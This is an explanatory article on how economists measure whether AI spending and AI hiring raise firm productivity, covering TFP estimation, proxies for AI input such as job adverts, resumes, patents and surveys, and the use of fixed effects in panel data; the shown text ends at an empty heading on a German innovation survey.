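# Do AI investment and AI hiring make firms more productive? The evidence from firm-level panel data

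## What revenue per employee and total factor productivity measure

Economists follow the same companies over several years and compare each company's productivity with its spending on AI or its hiring of people who can build it. They mostly measure productivity as revenue per employee or as total factor productivity (TFP). Revenue per employee is a firm's yearly sales divided by its number of employees. TFP is the part of a firm's output that its measured labour, capital and other inputs do not account for. Either measure can rise while the other stays the same, so the choice between them can change a study's result.

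There is evidence that AI speeds up particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which customer support agents became more productive with an AI assistant, and randomised trials in which software developers completed more tasks with AI. These gains may not show up in the firm's accounts, even before subtracting the cost of the AI. If developers write code faster but testers don't work any faster, the code waits to be tested. If support agents answer sooner but no more customers call, the firm gains only once it gives the agents other work or employs fewer of them.

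Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, most of them finance chiefs. On average, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effect on their firm's revenue and headcount imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that better work takes time to turn into sales. But both figures are based on the executives' own estimates, and the same gap could appear if they overrated AI's effect.

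### Revenue per employee

The calculation needs only two numbers, and listed companies publish both. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, a study of Chinese listed firms, divide a firm's main business revenue for the year by its employees at the end of that year. In growth rates (strictly, in changes of logarithms) the measure is a subtraction:

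growth in revenue per employee = growth in revenue − growth in employment

Layoffs immediately raise revenue per employee unless sales fall just as fast. Using year-end headcounts exaggerates the increase. If a firm dismisses a tenth of its staff in December, its revenue per employee rises by 11%, because a full year of sales, nearly all made by the larger workforce, is divided by the smaller year-end headcount.

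Revenue per employee also depends on prices and equipment. A firm that charges 5% more and loses no customers has 5% more revenue per employee, though nobody works any differently. Syverson (2010) points out in *What Determines Productivity?* that two producers with the same technology can have quite different output per worker if one uses much more capital, perhaps only because capital is cheaper where it operates.

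Revenue per employee is most likely to mislead when a firm outsources work. If a firm hands its payroll or call centre to a contractor, its headcount falls but its sales stay the same. *Measuring Productivity*, the OECD's 2001 manual for national statisticians, states that outsourcing raises labour productivity based on gross output, whether or not technology or efficiency has changed. It adds that labour productivity based on value added, meaning sales minus purchases from other firms, tends to be less sensitive to outsourcing. Value added falls by the amount the firm pays the contractor, which offsets the fall in headcount.

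### Total factor productivity

TFP starts from a production function, a formula that relates a firm's output to its inputs. Economists most often use the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A K^a L^b

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponents a and b state how strongly output responds to each input, so that with a = 0.3 a firm with 1% more capital produces about 0.3% more. Taking logarithms and solving for A gives:

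ln A = ln Y − a ln K − b ln L

If a and b add up to one (constant returns to scale, where doubling both inputs doubles output), the same equation shows how the two measures are related:

ln(Y/L) = ln A + a ln(K/L)

Output per worker can thus rise because A rises or because each worker has more capital. Baslandze and colleagues applied this split to their survey, using values of a from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the sector. Extra capital per worker explained about 15% of the gain in revenue per employee implied by the executives' answers. They counted the rest as a rise in A.

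TFP, the A in the production function, is a residual, so estimating it does not show what it consists of. Syverson calls it in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". It includes the effects of more able staff and better managers if the measured inputs do not capture them. Measured output, Y, excludes anything the accounts leave out, such as data systems that a firm's staff build for later use.

A hypothetical firm shows what TFP does correct for. The firm has 100 employees, $10 million of capital and $20 million of revenue, and it buys $10 million of materials and services, so its value added is $10 million. It then outsources a fifth of its operations to a contractor, which charges $2 million a year. The firm cuts 20 employees and $2 million of equipment, and its sales stay the same. TFP here uses value added for Y, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7.

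| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20m | $20m |
| Purchases from other firms | $10m | $12m |
| Value added | $10m | $8m |
| Capital | $10m | $8m |
| Employees | 100 | 80 |
| Revenue per employee | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| TFP | 0.1995 | 0.1995 |

Revenue per employee has jumped by 25% and TFP has not moved.

The result depends on accounting for purchases correctly. If revenue replaces value added and capital and labour remain the only inputs, TFP also rises by 25%, because the formula leaves out the contractor's bill. An economist who uses sales has to add purchases as a third input. With exponents of 0.15 for capital, 0.35 for labour and 0.5 for purchases, the firm's TFP rises by about 2%. This small increase remains because the formula treats bought-in work as an imperfect substitute for the firm's own. The OECD manual describes the measure that includes purchases as conceptually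 the best one for technical change in an industry, though it requires more data.

This matters especially for AI because a firm that replaces twenty clerks with a software subscription has, in accounting terms, outsourced their work. Baslandze and colleagues worked with revenue, capital and headcount, so they warn that their residual may mix real efficiency with changes in purchased inputs and markups.

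### Estimating the exponents

The table took a and b as given. In practice economists must find them, and the obvious method, a regression of log output on log capital and log labour across many firms, gives wrong answers. Written out, the regression is

ln Y = c + a ln K + b ln L + ω + ε

where c is a constant, ω is the part of productivity that the firm's managers can see and the economist cannot, and ε is noise. Managers who know that their firm is doing well hire more people. Labour and ω then rise together, and the regression credits labour with output that came from ω. Levinsohn and Petrin (2000), in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables*, work through the likeliest case, in which labour responds to ω more strongly than capital does, and find that b tends to come out too high and a too low. The error carries over into TFP. If the true b is 0.6 and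 the estimate is 0.7, a firm that expands its workforce by 10% on unchanged capital appears about 1% less productive than it is. Unproductive firms also tend to close and drop out of the data, which adds a bias of its own.

Researchers can also estimate the exponents a and b from a firm's accounts instead of running a regression. A firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output, so cost shares can be used to estimate a and b. Syverson usually starts this way in his own work. The method assumes that firms can adjust their inputs freely, which is doubtful for factories and hard-to-find specialists.

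The other way is to infer ω from something observable. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed using investment in 1996, and *Theory and practice of total-factor productivity estimation* (Rovigatti and Mollisi, 2018) describes their method and its successors. A firm's investment depends on ω and on the capital it already has. If investment always rises with ω, the economist can express ω as an unknown function of investment and capital. The economist first regresses output on labour and a flexible polynomial in investment and capital. The polynomial controls for ω, which removes the bias from the coefficient on labour.

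Capital needs a second step because it also appears in the polynomial. Olley and Pakes split this year's ω into a part predictable from last year's ω and a surprise. The firm chose this year's capital a year ago, before the surprise, so capital and the surprise should be uncorrelated. The economist picks the value of a that makes them uncorrelated. A further correction uses each firm's estimated chance of survival to account for firms that close.

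Investment is an awkward signal because many firms invest nothing for years and then a great deal at once, and the method cannot use a firm that reports zero investment. Such firms made up over half the sample in the Chilean manufacturing data that Levinsohn and Petrin studied. They used materials or electricity instead, because nearly every firm buys these every year and purchases rise quickly when business is good.

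Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, identified a weakness in the first step of both versions. If a firm chooses its labour at the same moment as its materials and on the same information, labour is a function of materials and capital. The polynomial then absorbs labour along with ω, leaving no variation from which to estimate b. They therefore estimate b in the second step. Jeffrey Wooldridge's 2009 method instead estimates the two steps together, as two equations, by the generalised method of moments, which picks the coefficients that bring the correlations that should be zero as close to zero as the data allow. This avoids the problem in the first step and makes reliable standard errors easy to compute. Zeng and colleagues use Wooldridge's method for their Chinese firms.

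All of these methods assume that the signal reflects only ω. A firm with a sudden rush of orders will buy more materials even if it is no more efficient than before, and economists using these methods will then mistake demand for productivity. Doraszelski and Li (2025), in *Production Function Estimation without Invertibility*, show that economists can test this assumption and that a simple change to the first step removes much of the bias when the assumption fails.

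The choice of method matters more for detecting a small AI effect than for ranking firms. Syverson argues that it seldom matters much, because productivity differs far more between firms than between methods. *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity* (De Loecker and Syverson, 2021) reports that in a typical narrowly defined North American manufacturing industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about twice the output from the same inputs as one at the 10th. But an error of 0.1 in a single exponent can create or hide an AI effect of 1% or 2%.

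### Revenue-based and physical TFP

Even with perfect exponents, Y is rarely a count of things produced. Haltiwanger (2016), in *Firm Dynamics and Productivity*, notes that most databases on firms contain no prices, so researchers take a firm's revenue and divide it by a price index for its whole industry. That removes general inflation. It leaves in whatever the firm charges above or below its competitors, and the result is revenue-based TFP. Physical TFP uses actual quantities. For a single product the two have a simple relation:

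revenue-based TFP = price × physical TFP

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, computed both physical and revenue-based TFP using US census records that gave quantities as well as sales. The records covered eleven very uniform products, including ready-mixed concrete, cardboard boxes and white bread. The two measures were highly correlated, but plants with high physical TFP tended to charge lower prices, presumably because they passed some of their savings on to customers, while plants with high revenue-based TFP tended to charge higher prices. Revenue-based TFP, the usual measure, therefore understates the efficiency of a firm that competes on low prices and overstates that of a firm whose product is in demand.

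A successful new product has the same effect. Suppose a firm uses AI to design a better appliance and makes as many units as before, with the same staff, machines and materials, but customers now pay 10% more for each. Revenue-based TFP rises by 10%, while physical TFP, counted in appliances, stays the same. If AI instead lets the firm make 10% more units from the same inputs, but competition pushes its price down by 9%, physical TFP rises by 10% and revenue-based TFP hardly changes.

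Whether the first case is a defect of the measure depends on why customers pay more. Syverson accepts revenue as a measure of output, and even thinks it desirable, where prices fully reflect quality, because one better appliance counts as more output. The measure is flawed when the higher price reflects market power, such as the lack of a nearby rival. Revenue data alone cannot separate quality from market power, and most firms that use AI, such as banks and software companies, have no natural unit to count instead, like the cubic yard for concrete, which is much the same everywhere.

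This distinction affects how to read the AI results. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms that had invested in AI to develop products or reach customers had larger gains in revenue-based TFP, while firms that mainly wanted to cut labour costs showed no clear gain. Growth in sales would produce that pattern even if firms needed just as many inputs to make each unit.

### Panel data and the coefficient on AI input

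Panel data cover the same firms over several years. Zeng and colleagues, for example, use yearly data on over 3,000 firms from 2016 to 2022, though not every firm appears in every year. A single year's data would show only whether firms with more AI are more productive than firms with less. That comparison is a poor guide to AI's effect because productivity gaps between firms persist. De Loecker and Syverson report that firms near the top of their industry in productivity one year are likely to be near the top the next. With a panel, an economist can check whether a firm's productivity changed after its use of AI did.

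The usual tool is a regression. Leaving out two terms that concern how far AI has spread in a firm's technical field, the one that Zeng and colleagues run has this form:

productivity next year = β × AI input this year + controls + firm constant + year constant + error

AI input is the study's measure of the firm's commitment to AI. The controls are the firm's size, debt and stock market valuation. The constants are fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between firms and shocks common to all of them. The coefficient β is the difference in next year's productivity associated with one more unit of AI input, with everything else in the equation equal. If productivity is in logarithms, AI input is the percentage of employees with AI skills, and β is 0.02, then a firm where that percentage rises by one point tends to have productivity about 2% higher the following year. The regression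 alone does not show that AI caused the difference.

The size of β is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of AI input. Baslandze and colleagues, who compare firms at one point in time, measured AI input in the same survey both as whether a firm invested in AI and as how much it spent. Revenue per employee grew 1.0 percentage point faster at firms that invested anything in AI in 2025 than at firms that did not. Spending 10% more was associated with growth only 0.01 percentage points higher. Among firms that spent anything, the amount had no statistically clear relation to the 2025 gain in revenue per employee.

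## Ways of counting how much a firm puts into AI

Company accounts normally have no separate line for AI, so researchers count something related: the AI specialists a firm employs or advertises for, the computer equipment on its books, the mentions of AI in its annual report, its patents, the AI products it has installed, or the use and spending that its managers report in a survey. These measures can rank firms differently. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the data sources, Babina (2026) argues that studies can reach different conclusions because their data measure different things, such as inventing AI or merely using it.

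### AI skills in job adverts and resumes

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measures AI hiring at listed US firms using two sources. Burning Glass, a labour market data company, supplied over 180 million job adverts from 2007 and 2010–2018, with standardised tags for the skills each job required. Cognism, which collects employment profiles for sales teams, supplied about 535 million resumes. The resumes covered about 64% of the US workforce in 2018 and slightly overrepresented skilled staff.

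Other researchers had searched for AI terms from a list they drew up in advance. Such a list can include too much, and it soon lacks the newest tools. Babina and colleagues instead used the adverts to work out which of about 15,000 skills belong to AI. They started from four core terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. Every skill then gets a score:

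score of a skill = adverts that require the skill and contain a core term ÷ all adverts that require the skill

Each skill's score is the share of job adverts listing it that also contain a core AI term, either among the required skills or in the job title. TensorFlow, a software library for building machine learning models, scores 0.9, while Microsoft Office scores 0.003. General data skills also score low, with data modelling at 0.04.

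The score of an advert is the average over all the skills it requires, and an advert with an average above 0.1 counts as an AI job. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Firms’ Technology Use with Employees’ Job Data*, an earlier presentation of the method, give this example:

| Required skill | Score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.00 |
| Research | 0.01 |
| Software engineering | 0.04 |
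| Data mining | 0.16 |
| Apache Hadoop | 0.21 |
| MapReduce | 0.29 |
| Text mining | 0.63 |
| Machine learning | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.29** |

Averaging makes the result depend on how many skills the employer lists. An advert that asks for machine learning and nine skills with a score of zero averages 0.1, just too low to count as an AI job. In the same presentation, an advert for a "developer programs engineer" lists TensorFlow with eight more general requirements, such as Java, technical writing and teamwork. It counts as an AI job because it averages 0.15, of which TensorFlow accounts for 0.1. Babina and colleagues chose the cut-off after reading adverts, and their results hold with cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15.

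Resumes have no standardised skill tags, so as a last step Babina and colleagues searched every job on every resume for the 67 skills with the highest scores. A person counts as an AI worker in a given year if one of these terms appears in the job title or description, in a patent from that year or the next two, or in a publication or award from that year or the next. The firm's AI input is the share of its US employees who count as AI workers. Although the resumes date from July 2021, the series stops in 2018 because people are slow to update their profiles.

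Babina and colleagues prefer the resumes to the adverts because an advert counts even if nobody takes the job, and because adverts leave out specialists who arrive when the firm buys another company. About 35% of the adverts also lack an employer's name, so nobody can assign them to a firm. Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, add that adverts understate AI at firms that already employ people with the skills or do not advertise AI jobs publicly.

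Searching resumes for AI abbreviations can produce false matches. "CV" can stand for computer vision but usually means curriculum vitae, and "ai" is a common French verb form. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of AI workers who move between US firms, removed 135,550 employee records with such false matches, about 9.5% of the original sample.

AI workers are also rare. In the resumes that Babina and colleagues matched to listed firms, their share of employees rose from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, it did not rise at the median firm, but it rose by 0.35 percentage points at the 90th percentile and by 2.22 points at the 99th. Any productivity effect estimated from these data therefore comes largely from a minority of firms. AI hiring was still concentrated in 2025, when 1% of hiring firms posted almost 90% of AI-related adverts, according to Hiring Lab, the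 research arm of the job site Indeed.

Measuring a firm's AI investment by its share of AI workers counts all those workers equally, whether they build a lasting data system or run one-off analyses. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) use job descriptions to identify AI jobs that build organization capital, the lasting knowledge embedded in a firm's own systems, data and routines.

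### Keyword lists for Chinese listed firms

Zeng and colleagues used fixed keyword lists to study Chinese firms. They measured AI talent from job adverts, AI assets from the notes to the accounts, and what they call AI strategy from the management discussion in annual reports. They put the three measures on a common scale and added them into one index.

For the talent measure, an advert is AI-related if its title or description contains at least one keyword. Most of the keywords are specific, such as PyTorch or reinforcement learning, but the list also includes "drone", "image sensor" and "welding robot". An advert for a technician to maintain welding robots therefore counts as much as one for a machine learning engineer. Under Babina and colleagues' method, "welding robot" would score highly only if the adverts that mention it usually also mentioned machine learning or another core term.

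The asset list is much looser, and counts office computers, payroll software and company websites as AI assets. CSMAR, a Chinese financial data company, compiled the list and applied it to the fixed and intangible assets that firms itemise in the notes to their accounts. The keywords for fixed assets include "computer", "server", "network" and "communication equipment". Those for intangible assets include "software", "system", "data", "technology" and "website", and "AI" is only one of the twenty.

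The summary statistics that Zeng and colleagues report confirm how much this takes in. The logarithm of AI assets averages 19.127, which corresponds to about 200 million, presumably in yuan since the figures come from Chinese accounts. Hardly any firm has none. Firms without such assets evidently enter the data as zero, about 19 below the average, so even a few of them would widen the spread a great deal. If a fraction p of the observations were zero, they alone would produce a variance of

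p/(1 − p) × 19.127²

Zeng and colleagues report a variance of 3.483², or about 12.1, so p cannot exceed about 3%, which means at least 97% of the yearly observations have "AI assets". Acharya and colleagues found that only 20% of their US listed firms had installed any AI product by 2021. The countries and samples differ, but not enough to make it plausible that 97% of firms had AI.

The measure is also closely correlated with company size. In a regression by Zeng and colleagues, a firm with 10% more total assets had about 8% more AI assets. An effect estimated from this measure is best read as the effect of information technology in general, including AI.

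Taking logarithms adds a further distortion. When a firm with none of these assets buys 200 million worth, its measured AI input rises by 19. When a firm that already has 200 million worth buys the same amount, its input rises by 0.7. The few firms at zero can therefore have a large influence on the result, and a firm may be at zero only because its notes do not itemise the equipment.

Even with a strict keyword list, an asset measure would miss some AI spending. It includes the salaries of people who build an AI system only if the firm capitalises them, meaning it records them as an investment rather than a running cost. It also normally leaves out monthly subscriptions to AI services, which are recorded as running costs.

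### Mentions in annual reports

Counting words in annual reports has the same keyword problem. Zeng and colleagues' list of keywords for AI strategy includes "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "mobile payment", "digital marketing" and "Internet finance", so a supermarket chain raises its AI count by reporting that its tills now accept mobile payments.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords to find every paragraph of a US annual report that contains an AI term, then grades the firm from 1 to 5 on what those paragraphs describe. A firm that mentions no current use of AI gets 1, and a firm where AI is central to strategy and financial performance gets 5. This is a much better measure than a word count because a passing mention should add little to the grade. But the grade still depends on what managers choose to write. They may emphasize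 AI because investors like it, or leave out a tool that gives them an advantage over competitors.

### AI patents

Patents are public, dated and sorted by technology, so they are easy to count over many years. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), a study of Chinese listed firms, identifies AI patents by their International Patent Classification codes and includes subsidiaries' patents in the parent company's count. It counts applications rather than granted patents, because approval can take several years and many recent AI applications are still pending.

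The choice of codes or keywords makes a large difference here too. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison of four definitions of an AI patent, in which AI's share of all US patents ranges from 3% to 17%. A more basic limitation is that patents record invention rather than use. A bank can depend heavily on a supplier's fraud detection software without having any AI patents. Zeng and colleagues left patents out of their index for a different reason. They already used patents to measure how far AI had spread in each technical field, so including them in the index would have made the two variables related by construction.

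### Records of installed products

Acharya and colleagues used a commercial database, SWZD, that lists the software and hardware installed at individual company sites. They dated a firm's adoption of AI from the first installation, at any of its sites, of an AI product such as TensorFlow, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning or Dataiku. Their sample had 2,600 listed US firms, all outside finance and with at least one patent. Of these, 518 had adopted AI by 2021, the earliest in 2016.

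A precise date lets researchers compare productivity before and after adoption. But the measure records only whether a firm uses AI, not how much, so a firm where one team installs TensorFlow, which is free, counts the same as a firm that rebuilds its whole business around AI. The records are also not entirely independent of the hiring measures, since SWZD draws on job adverts as well as interviews with IT executives and vendors' customer lists. The sample ends in 2021, so it contains no chatbots such as ChatGPT.

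### Surveys and spending

Asking firms directly avoids the need for a proxy, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Castellacci cites a US survey in which 7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services and 17% reported using it in any business function. In surveys of US workers, 35% to 40% report using AI on the job, while the main US survey of firms long put adoption at 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of that gap to how the surveys measure adoption.

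Surveys of firms and surveys of workers may differ partly because they measure different things. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that employees can use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that firms can adopt AI without their workers using it in their own tasks. In their US survey, from the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia at around the same time and found that 69% of the firms used some AI. A study that splits firms into users and non-users would therefore count very different shares of firms as users, depending on which survey it relied on. Many surveys also question each firm only once, so their data do not form a panel.

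Spending puts salaries, servers and subscriptions into one unit, but firms rarely publish how much they spend on AI. Babina and colleagues found no systematic data on AI investment by individual firms, only estimates of worldwide investment of around $140 billion a year. Researchers usually have to ask firms directly, as Baslandze and colleagues did in their survey of executives. Executives then have to decide how much of a general software contract counts as AI, and two with identical contracts may answer differently. Spending figures also exclude free software, and they can fall while a firm's use of AI grows, if prices drop.

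### Stock against flow

The share of AI workers in resumes is a stock, meaning what a firm has at a given moment, while the share of AI jobs in adverts reflects a flow, meaning what it adds over a period. The two shares can move quite differently.

Suppose a retailer has 10,000 employees, 50 of them AI specialists. One year it advertises 400 jobs, all for shop assistants, so the AI share of its job adverts is zero even though it still employs the 50 specialists. The next year it advertises only 100 jobs, ten of them for AI specialists. The AI share of its adverts rises to 10%, while the AI share of its workforce rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Much of the rise in the advert share comes from the drop in other hiring.

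Productivity this year presumably depends on all the AI capability a firm has built up, so a flow needs converting into a stock. The standard method for machinery is to add each year's investment to what remains of the old stock:

stock this year = (1 − d) × stock last year + investment this year

Here d is the rate at which the old stock loses value. Researchers have long experience choosing d for buildings and machines, but any choice is close to a guess for AI skills and models, some of which become outdated within a couple of years.

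Babina and colleagues checked how well their two hiring measures agree by ranking firms on each and correlating the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rose from 0.27 in 2010 to 0.48 in 2018. After they controlled for industry, size, location and other characteristics, the 2018 figure was 0.50. They call this high, and it supports using adverts where resumes are unavailable. But many firms could still rank high on one measure and low on the other, and random error in a measure of AI input tends to bias the estimated effect towards zero.

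### Build against buy

Measures of AI hiring can miss firms that buy AI systems instead of building them. Two insurers might automate the same claims work, one by hiring five machine learning engineers and the other by subscribing to a finished product. A hiring measure counts the engineers at the first insurer but may record zero for the second, although both use AI to the same extent. If the subscription makes the second insurer more productive, a regression counts that gain among firms without AI and understates the effect of AI.

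| Measure | Stock or flow | AI built in-house | AI bought from a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers in resumes | Stock | Yes | Only if employees mention it |
| AI job adverts | Flow | Yes | Only if adverts mention it |
| AI-classed assets | Stock | Only costs the firm capitalises | Equipment and licences, rarely subscriptions |
| Mentions in annual reports | Neither | If the firm writes about it | If the firm writes about it |
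| AI patents | Flow | Patented inventions only | No |
| Installed AI products | Date of first installation | If built with a listed tool | If the product is listed |
| Surveys of use | Use at the time | Usually | Usually |
| Money spent | Flow | Yes | Yes |

Few studies compare firms that build AI with firms that buy it. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found only six that did. Another eleven used data that covered only one of the two groups, as patent studies do with firms that develop AI. Studies of one vendor's customers include only firms that buy it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), for example, matched listed companies to the date they first adopted OpenAI's business product. In such data, a firm that buys from one of OpenAI's competitors instead looks the same as a firm without AI.

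To address the objection that counting AI specialists misses firms that buy AI, Babina and colleagues searched the job descriptions in their resumes for the names of outside AI products, such as IPsoft's Amelia. They added those employees to the count and obtained similar results. This helps only where employees named the product on their resumes. A better defence is that firms that buy AI may also build it. Castellacci cites a survey of European firms from early 2020 in which firms that bought AI tools tended to build them as well. If so, the number of specialists is a rough guide to both.

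That defence is weaker for generative AI, which people can use without knowing how to build it. Castellacci describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG took an off-the-shelf AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it KPMG's own records of past software migrations. KPMG trained no model and put its effort into choosing which documents to include. The consultants who now use the assistant don't need any AI skills that a keyword search would find on their resumes.

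Job adverts can pick up some of these users if researchers change what they look for. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) counts any US advert that mentions generative AI, either as a required skill or as part of the work, so it includes an advert for a marketing assistant who will draft copy with a chatbot. Across industries, these mentions correlate well with how often executives discuss using generative AI on earnings calls. But the measure still misses a firm that gives the same chatbot to its existing staff and hires nobody.

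## What firm and year fixed effects remove, and what they leave

However a study measures AI use, firms that use a lot of AI differ from other firms in many ways. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) examined which German firms took up AI, using survey answers from 2019 to 2025. Firms that did research and development continuously were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms that did not innovate. Larger firms, firms with more graduates and firms that saw a threat from new competitors were also more likely to use it. Many of these firms would probably be more productive than others even without AI. Firm and year fixed effects are the standard way to remove such differences, but they remove only those that stay the same over time.

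### The equation and a two-firm example

The standard equation is

y_it = β AI_it + α_i + λ_t + ε_it

Here, i is the firm, t is the year, y is the logarithm of revenue per employee, and β is again the coefficient on AI input.

The firm fixed effect, α_i, is a separate constant for each firm. It absorbs everything about the firm that stays the same over the period, such as its industry, its location and its founding history. The year fixed effect, λ_t, is a separate constant for each year. It absorbs whatever moves all firms equally, such as inflation or a recession. The error, ε_it, is the remaining movement in productivity that is specific to one firm in one year.

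Two invented firms show how much the constants can matter. AI input is the percentage of employees with AI skills.

| | AI share, year 1 | AI share, year 2 | Log revenue per employee, year 1 | Log revenue per employee, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 4 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Firm B | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.01 |

A pooled regression treats these as four unrelated observations and fits a line through them. Its slope is about 0.22, which would mean one more percentage point of AI staff goes with 24% more revenue per employee. Nearly all of that slope comes from the gap between the firms. Firm A earns about 2.7 times as much per employee as firm B, and already did in the first year.

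Adding firm constants has the same effect as subtracting each firm's own average from its figures. Firm A's AI share is then half a point below its average in year 1 and half a point above it in year 2, while its log revenue per employee goes from 0.01 below average to 0.01 above. The slope falls to 0.02. But firm B's revenue per employee also grew, by 0.01, without any AI. Year constants remove this common growth:

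β = (0.02 − 0.01) / (1 − 0) = 0.01

The estimate is now 1% per percentage point of AI staff. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It is valid only if firm A would have grown as fast as firm B had firm A's AI share stayed at 4%, an assumption known as parallel trends.

Real companies can produce a similar reversal. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, which grades large US companies from 1 to 5 on their use of AI, technology companies with the top grade had about 32% more revenue per employee than those with the bottom grade. When firm and year constants were added to the regression, the difference became about −7%. One of Zeng and colleagues' estimates for Chinese firms also changes when firm constants are added. The US AI grades alone explain only 0.5% of the variation in log revenue per employee, but the grades and constants together explain 96%. Most of the variation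 is therefore between companies that already differed widely, which leaves little for estimating an effect of AI.

### Shocks that hit one firm

Suppose firm A appointed a new chief executive in year 2 who raised revenue by 1% through renegotiating contracts. That alone would produce the estimate of 0.01, even if the AI specialists achieved nothing. A larger sample would average out such events only if they were unrelated to AI hiring. But a new chief executive may well decide to hire AI specialists, so the two changes will often happen at the same time.

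A demand boom can raise both AI investment and measured productivity, even if AI has no effect. When customers want more of what a firm sells, its revenue per employee rises and it has more money for AI. Firm fixed effects don't remove this because the boom is new to the firm, and year fixed effects don't because other firms didn't have it. Firm fixed effects also don't remove lasting differences in growth. If a firm's management improves a little every year, its productivity will grow faster than its competitors' with or without AI. Researchers need other tools, such as instrumental variables, to separate these cases from an effect of AI.

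Two companies in the S&P 500 data show how much a few shocks can matter. With firm and year fixed effects, market value relative to assets was about 21% lower at the top AI grade than at the bottom one for companies outside the technology sector. This was odd, since investors should welcome a successful use of AI. Yu and colleagues traced much of the result to Align Technology, which makes dental aligners, and Paycom, which sells payroll software. Both had moved deeper into AI while their market values fell, Align's because patients put off dental work and Paycom's because a new product reduced its existing sales and fewer new customers signed up. Without these two companies, the gap shrank to about 12%. The sample had 510 companies, but only 19 outside technology had reached the top grade.

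Economists can remove some shocks by replacing the year constants with a separate constant for each sector in each year. A software company is then compared only with other software companies in the same year, so a boom across the software sector no longer looks like an effect of AI, though a boom at a single company still could. Among technology companies, market value rose with the AI grade when the regression had ordinary year constants, but that relation mostly disappeared with sector-by-year constants.

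### Long differences

A long difference removes the firm constant by subtraction. The economist takes each firm's first and last year and ignores those in between:

change in y over k years = β × change in AI input over k years + constant + error

The firm constant is the same in both years, so it cancels. The remaining constant captures the growth common to all firms, as year fixed effects do. With only two years of data, long differences and fixed effects give identical answers, so the two-firm example again yields 0.01. With more years, the two methods differ because a fixed-effects regression also uses every small movement of a firm around its own average.

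Long differences suit AI because its benefits may take years to arrive. If a firm hires specialists in 2012 and their system starts to raise productivity in 2015, comparing 2012 with 2013 misses the gain, while comparing 2010 with 2018 captures it. But a longer period also leaves more time for a merger or a change of management, which could also affect productivity. The method also yields only one observation per firm and excludes firms that close before the last year.

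### Why removing firm averages magnifies measurement error

Every measure of AI input contains errors, and fixed effects worsen the bias those errors cause. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, report that once economists remove individual effects, the estimates often come out "too low" and statistically insignificant. The usual explanation is that measurement error makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

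Let V be the variance of firms' true AI input and E the variance of the error in measuring it. If the errors are random, a regression in levels, meaning one without firm constants, recovers this share of the true effect:

share recovered in levels = V / (V + E)

This sets aside the bias from lasting differences between firms. Now take changes from one year to the next. If a firm's true AI input in one year has a correlation of ρ with its input the year before, the variance of the true change is 2(1 − ρ)V. With ρ close to one this is small, because AI input hardly moves. The errors of the two years do not cancel if they are independent. They add up, to a variance of 2E. The twos drop out, leaving

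share recovered in differences = (1 − ρ)V / ((1 − ρ)V + E)

Suppose E is one fifth of V and ρ is 0.9. In levels, the regression recovers 1/1.2, or 0.83, of the true effect. In one-year differences, it recovers 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If AI raises productivity by 3%, the economist would find 2.5% in levels and 1% in differences, and might conclude that AI has little effect.

Longer differences recover more, because true AI input has time to change while the error stays the same size. If the correlation keeps falling by a tenth of its value each year, the shares are:

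| Comparison | Correlation between first and last year | Share of true effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | – | 0.83 |
| 1-year difference | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 3-year difference | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 5-year difference | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 8-year difference | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Babina and colleagues' resume data show that AI input changes slowly at most firms. Many of the year-to-year changes that a fixed-effects regression relies on may come from employees who updated their profiles late.

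The bias is smaller if the measurement errors persist from year to year. A firm whose engineers rarely mention their tools on their resumes will have too low an AI count every year, and the firm fixed effect removes that error. If the errors had the same year-to-year correlation as true AI input, 0.9, the share of the effect recovered in differences would return to 0.83. Researchers seldom know how persistent their errors are, so a small fixed-effects estimate is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks.

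### The German innovation survey

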